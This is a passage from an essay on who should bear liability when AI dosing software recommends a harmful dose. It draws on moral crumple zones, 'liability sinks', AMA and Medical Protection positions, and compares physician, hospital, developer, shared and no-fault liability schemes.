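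In the spironolactone case, each of these can fall on someone different. The developer set no limit on the age of test results, which led the program to propose 50 mg. The hospital deserves most of the blame if its managers gave the physician ten minutes to review forty proposals. The physician owes the patient an explanation because she signed the prescription, and her malpractice insurer may pay any compensation.

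The physician would bear more of the blame if her screen showed yesterday's potassium of 5.7, as would the other clinic if it saw the result and told nobody.

Payment can't replace an explanation. A cheque from an insurer doesn't tell the patient whether the program still raises doses on five-week-old results.

### The moral crumple zone and the liability sink

The argument against leaving liability with the signing physician has three steps:

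1. Someone deserves blame for a harm only if she knew of the danger, or could reasonably have found out, and could have prevented it.
2. A physician who signs doses in large batches has little chance of doing either.
3. Her signature therefore moves blame to her from the people who designed and installed the software, without making the patient safer.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for an accident she had limited power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

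One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in one part of the system, so the operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full. They shut off pumps that the reactor needed, and newspapers blamed human error. Another case is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. She thinks they had enough information to recover, but two of the three had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft.

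A physician who never received the outside potassium result is in much the same position as the Three Mile Island operators. If the result of 5.7 was on her screen, her position is closer to that of the pilots, and it is harder to argue that she had no real control.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the lawsuits and headlines focused on the machine. Elish points out that the technicians had no way of knowing it had malfunctioned, and that investigators had months to find the fault before the public heard about it. She draws on a few famous accidents and their press coverage, so her work does not show how often courts blame the wrong person. She also accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall, so a system can be unfair to its operators and still make passengers safer.

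Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* that clinicians could take the legal blame for a system's errors without having had real control over them. They say this could happen in England because a claim over defective software is hard and costly to prove, while a negligence claim against the doctor needs less evidence. The doctor's employer then pays, but only after the doctor is found to be at fault. The doctor could ask the developer to contribute, but the developer's contract may rule that out.

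Lawton, who runs clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, lists himself in the paper's declaration of interests as a potential liability sink, meaning a clinician who could be held liable for the software's errors. The paper predicts what courts will do without counting past cases. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, contrary to that prediction, the appeals court let the claim against the software company proceed even though the surgeon had signed all thirty orders.

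### Testing the three steps

The first step is sound only because it includes what the physician could reasonably have found out. If blame required actual knowledge, she could avoid it by not reading the chart. But a sound rule about blame doesn't settle who pays, since employers already pay for their employees' negligence without having done anything wrong themselves.

In some clinics, physicians do have little control over the doses they sign. A physician with 15 seconds per patient can't do much to check a dose, but physicians in the simulated intensive care ward, who had no time limit, stopped 83% of unsafe doses. A physician's control therefore depends largely on the hospital's schedule and on what the screen shows.

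The third step goes too far. The physician in the override example caught 8 of 20 wrong doses, so her signature did make patients safer. The better objection is that other people may take less care because she signs. A developer may not limit how old test results can be, and a hospital may skip its own testing, because each expects the physician to catch mistakes.

Suppose an age limit would have stopped 15 of those 20 wrong doses. Then 12 wrong doses reach patients with only the physician's review, 5 with only the age limit, and about 3 with both, if she still catches 40% of what remains. Patients are best off with both safeguards, but if nobody built the age limit because she signs the doses, they are worse off than they would be with the age limit alone. No one has measured how often that happens.

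Lawton and colleagues would redesign the software to inform the physician without recommending anything. For spironolactone, it might show the predicted potassium on 25 mg and 50 mg and leave the choice to her and the patient. Lawton and colleagues expect clinicians to accept liability more readily for decisions they understand. The redesign is a good idea when the right dose is in doubt, but a prediction based on the old potassium result of 4.6 would still have been wrong.

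### Three replies in favour of the physician's liability

Physicians can refuse to sign. A physician who finds ten minutes too short can approve ten proposals and leave thirty for later, so she always has some control. But the thirty patients have to wait, and some of them need the higher dose. She may also get into trouble with her managers if she does this every day. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* describes a California law, passed in 2026, that requires health facilities to make sure clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use AI tools. The law might help a physician who objects to the queue.

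Hospitals also pay physicians to use their judgement, and states license them to do it. This is a good reason to hold a physician accountable for deciding whether a breathless patient needs more spironolactone, but a weaker reason to hold her accountable for a result missing from a database, since medical training does not cover how a program gathers its data.

The best reply is that patients need one person who can't pass responsibility to someone else. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum on "the problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a computer system that each can blame another. Making a named physician responsible prevents some of this. Lawton and colleagues' own analysis supports the reply, because it shows that an injured patient's easiest claim is against the doctor. If Parliament freed doctors from liability and changed nothing else, some patients would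 get no compensation.

However, whoever explains a mistake doesn't also have to pay for it. The physician could find out what went wrong and tell the patient, while the hospital or the software developer compensates the patient.

### When nobody signs

Some people worry that software-adjusted dosing creates what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person seems fairly to blame. If MODI, the insulin app, raises a patient's dose and the patient is harmed, no clinician chose that dose, the developer did not foresee it, and punishing the software would be pointless.

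The usual reply is that organisations can answer for the dose. People at the company that made the app decided how it should handle a doubtful reading, how much testing was enough and when to start selling it. A court can order the company to hand over its test results and pay damages, and a regulator can make the company change the product.

This reply works well for payment and fairly well for explanation. A company may be unable to explain why a learned policy chose 24 units over 22, but it can explain why it thought the policy was safe to sell. The reply is weakest on blame, because an error can occur even when everyone took reasonable care. But drugs also injure people when nobody has made a mistake, and somebody can still compensate those people.

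Lawton and colleagues raise a harder question about the standard for judging such software. A developer that called it unfair to expect its program to perform as well as a reasonable clinician would be admitting that its product is worse than a clinician, and few hospitals would want to buy it.

In August 2026, a *JAMA* viewpoint predicted that AI alone will do better at the thinking parts of medicine than either physicians alone or physicians working with AI, according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*. A health AI executive and a technology investor who co-wrote the viewpoint have a commercial interest in that outcome, and nobody has shown that the prediction holds for heart failure tablets. But if it is right about dosing, a hospital that kept physicians in the process mainly to have someone to blame would be harming patients.

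### What the interested parties want

The American Medical Association has the most detailed position. Under its adopted policy, reprinted in its *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent harm. Anyone who forces physicians to use AI in a way that keeps them from reducing the risk should bear all the liability. Developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its failures and carry insurance.

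In the spironolactone case, that principle applies to three parties. The developer could have added an age limit, the hospital could have connected the program to outside laboratories, and the physician could have asked the patient about recent tests.

The policy also protects physicians who had no reason to know of concerns about a tool's safety. That seems fair, but it gives developers a reason to send physicians long lists of known problems, since a physician who has received one can no longer claim ignorance.

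The AMA added to this position in autumn 2026. Its October guidance on AI agents ties accountability to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm, according to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. Bruce's *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (2026) reports that a liability framework later that month divided responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems and criticized vendors' indemnification clauses. On 9 November, AMA delegates voted to seek laws that would make vendors, manufacturers or distributors liable for defective products and protect physicians who decline AI advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*.

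A law protecting physicians who decline AI advice would change little if it only stopped patients from treating a refusal as proof of negligence. But if it made every refusal legally safe while leaving every acceptance risky, it would unintentionally lead cautious physicians to refuse good doses too. Physicians in the simulated ward already said they would stop 29% of the safe doses.

John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Nolan (2026), in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs*, that "physicians must remain responsible for clinical decisions". That is consistent with asking vendors to pay for defects if physicians keep the decision and the duty to explain it, though this arrangement also suits the AMA's members. In the AMA's survey report *AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles as Confidence in Technology Grows* (2026), clear liability rules ranked highest among the regulatory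 actions physicians thought necessary for trust in AI.

Developers' positions depend on what they sell. Those whose software advises physicians tend to leave the final decision to the physician, as HeartWise's licence did. Doctronic, whose program is meant to act alone, insures it for malpractice but caps damages in its terms for patients.

Medical Protection, a non-profit that defends doctors in the UK and elsewhere against claims, has much the same financial interest as an insurer. Its *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) asks the British government to make AI developers strictly liable for defects. The paper gives an invented case close to the spironolactone one. Software wrongly recommends a higher dose for a 69-year-old woman on warfarin who has recently had diarrhoea and vomiting, and her GP follows the advice. A week later she is in hospital with a serious bleed. Medical Protection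 says the GP remains responsible for prescribing but the developer should also be liable.

The developer should probably pay something in that case, but it's an odd example because the patient had reported her illness. A stomach upset can change how warfarin works, so a careful GP had a reason to question the dose. The physician in the spironolactone case had no such clue unless she asked for one.

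Britain may change its product liability law. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, expected to consult on it in the second half of 2026, according to Medical Protection. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reported that the NHS body that handles negligence claims was drafting guidance on AI.

Patient advocates have focused on who may authorise the software. In *Artificial Intelligence and Drug Prescribing* (Worst Pills, Best Pills, 2026), Public Citizen asks Utah to suspend AI prescription renewals and wants medical boards rather than commerce departments to decide how AI enters clinical practice. It calls for "accountability measures" but doesn't say who should compensate an injured patient.

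KFF, a health policy organisation, reports polling in which more adults were open to AI in health care if a human did the final review. Respondents probably imagined a review that takes longer than 15 seconds.

### Five ways to divide the liability

| Who is liable | Who pays the spironolactone patient | Who gains a reason to prevent a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The signing physician | Her insurer or employer, if she was negligent | The physician |
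| The hospital | The hospital or its insurer, even if she was careful | Managers who set the queue and choose the software |
| The developer, as prescriber of record | The developer or its insurer | The developer, which can fix the program for every customer |
| Everyone, by degree of control | All three, in shares that a court sets | All three, but each less than if it paid alone |
| A no-fault fund | A fund that hospitals and developers pay into | Hospitals and developers, if their contributions rise with injuries |

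The strongest objection to holding the physician liable is that she can't repair the program. After the lawsuit she will check the date of every potassium result, but physicians at other clinics will still see the same screen.

Hospital liability would be hardest on small clinics. A rural practice can't easily test dosing software or survive a large damages award, so it may stop using a program that helps most of its patients. Shared insurance and outside testing would reduce the problem, but both cost money.

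A developer that became the prescriber of record would take on the liability a prescribing physician has now. Lawmakers could require this without licensing the software, which the AMA opposes. The main objection is that one software fault can injure many patients and exhaust the developer's insurance, so the developer may run out of money. The developer also has no way to learn about a blood test at another clinic unless its program asks the patient.

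Sharing liability by degree of control seems fairest, but it is expensive to work out and can leave the patient without the full award. Suppose the patient wins $600,000, and the court assigns half to the hospital, 30% to the developer and 20% to the physician. If each party pays only its own share and the developer has only $50,000 of the $180,000 it owes, the patient receives $130,000 less than the award. The court could let the patient collect everything from the hospital, but then the hospital bears the loss if the developer can't pay.

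A no-fault fund would pay patients without anyone having to prove negligence or a defect. The United States already compensates some vaccine injuries this way. Lawton and colleagues describe a related proposal from Helen Smith and Kit Fotheringham, in which clinicians and developers would pool the risk through insurance. *Accidental injustice* (Fotheringham and Smith, 2024) argues for planning legal responsibility before health services adopt AI.

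The strongest objection to a fund is that it can pay for the same mistake year after year without anyone having to explain it. Charging developers and hospitals more if they have more injuries would help, but injuries are rare enough that a small developer's record would be mostly luck. The fund would still have to decide whether the higher dose caused the admission, given that the patient's potassium was 5.7 before the patient took it.

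When a physician signs the dose, the hospital should probably pay the patient first and then recover money from the developer if the software was at fault. The patient can easily find the hospital, which is more likely than a new software company to have the money. The hospital also controls the length of the queue, and before buying the program it can insist on a limit on how old test results can be. The law would have to stop developers from using contracts to cap what the hospital can recover.

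The physician would still have to explain the dose to the patient, and to the licensing board if it asked. She would have less to fear from a lawsuit, so some physicians might check less carefully. But insurers already pay most malpractice awards, and a physician who ignored a potassium of 5.7 on her screen could still lose her licence.
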